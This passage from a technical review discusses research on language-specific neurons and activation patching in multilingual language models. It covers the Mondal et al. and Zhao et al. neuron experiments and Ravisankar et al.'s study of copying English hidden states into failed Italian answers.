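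They also tried changing the neurons while the model was answering. They held the neurons for the target language at a fixed value, such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language. On XNLI, this never raised a score by as much as a point. On XQuAD, the effects were larger but erratic:

| Neurons held at their average value | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no change | 41 | 38 | 56 |
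| Llama, LAPE | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Llama, percentile method | 39 | 34 | 61 |
| Mistral Nemo, no change | 39 | 38 | 47 |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | 42 | 35 | 24 |
| Mistral Nemo, percentile method | 11 | 26 | 46 |

Mondal and colleagues think the neurons also carry information needed for the task, which the fixed value erases. They add that setting neurons to zero did little harm, but this is true mainly of XNLI. On XQuAD, setting the LAPE neurons to zero reduced the share of Mistral Nemo's answers that exactly matched the correct one from 39% to 13% in Vietnamese and from 47% to 14% in Chinese.

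These findings contradict Zhao and colleagues' less directly than the title suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained Thai neurons on Thai text, whereas Mondal and colleagues trained Vietnamese neurons on English examples, and there is no obvious reason why that should improve a model's Vietnamese. Mondal and colleagues also considered only feed-forward neurons, while PLND covers attention as well. Together, the experiments suggest that training a small set of neurons can improve a model's command of a language, but they don't suggest that it can transfer a skill from English.

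If skills do carry over between languages, they seem more likely to do so through neurons that several languages share. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) pursues this idea in response to Mondal and colleagues by looking for a third language whose overlapping neurons might let it serve as a bridge between the other two. One difficulty is that, at least in BLOOM, more similar languages do not always share more neurons.

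### Copying English states into failed answers

The repairs so far change a model's weights or hold its neurons at fixed values. Activation patching can test whether a model that answered a question wrongly would have answered it correctly if its middle layers had processed the question as they process its English version. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can you map it to English?* on multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language.

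They began by measuring how well the model aligns each question with its English version. Take a story with two possible endings. The model's hidden states for the story with each ending should be closer to the same story and ending in English than to the version with the other ending:

S(French with ending i, English with ending i) > S(French with ending i, English with ending j)

S is the cosine similarity, and the question counts as aligned if this holds for all the endings. A stricter test also requires each matching pair to be more similar than two different endings in the same language. If the matching pairs have similarities of 0.92 and 0.91, the mismatched pairs 0.88, and the two French endings 0.95, the question passes the first test but fails the stricter one. At layer 14, 93% of the Hindi stories passed the first test, but only 65% passed the stricter one.

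Questions the model answered correctly in both languages were aligned more often than those it got right only in English. This held in 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and measure, but was statistically significant in only eight. The link could have other causes, since an awkward translation might make a question both harder to align and harder to answer.

Patching avoids this problem. For 148 reading questions that the model failed only in Italian, Ravisankar and colleagues copied the English hidden state at the second-to-last token into the Italian run. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. But the copied state might contain only the answer letter, in which case the corrections wouldn't show that the failures came from poor alignment with English. To check this, they also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter, which corrected about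 28% of the failures at the same layer.

The remaining 41 points depend on the content of the question, so this is better evidence than a gain in accuracy alone. In the last layer, by contrast, copying the English state at the final token corrected nearly every answer because it replaced the Italian run's answer with the English one. If a study had reported only the most successful layer, its almost perfect result would have shown nothing about how the model handles Italian.

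The method cannot be used as it stands to improve a model, because it needs an English version of the question that the model already answers correctly. The results also do not show that the correction has to come from English, because the researchers chose questions that the model got right in English and copied states only from English runs. A state from a successful Spanish run might have corrected the Italian answers just as well, as the shared-concept view would predict. If English states still worked better when the model was equally successful in both languages, that would be evidence that English has a special role.
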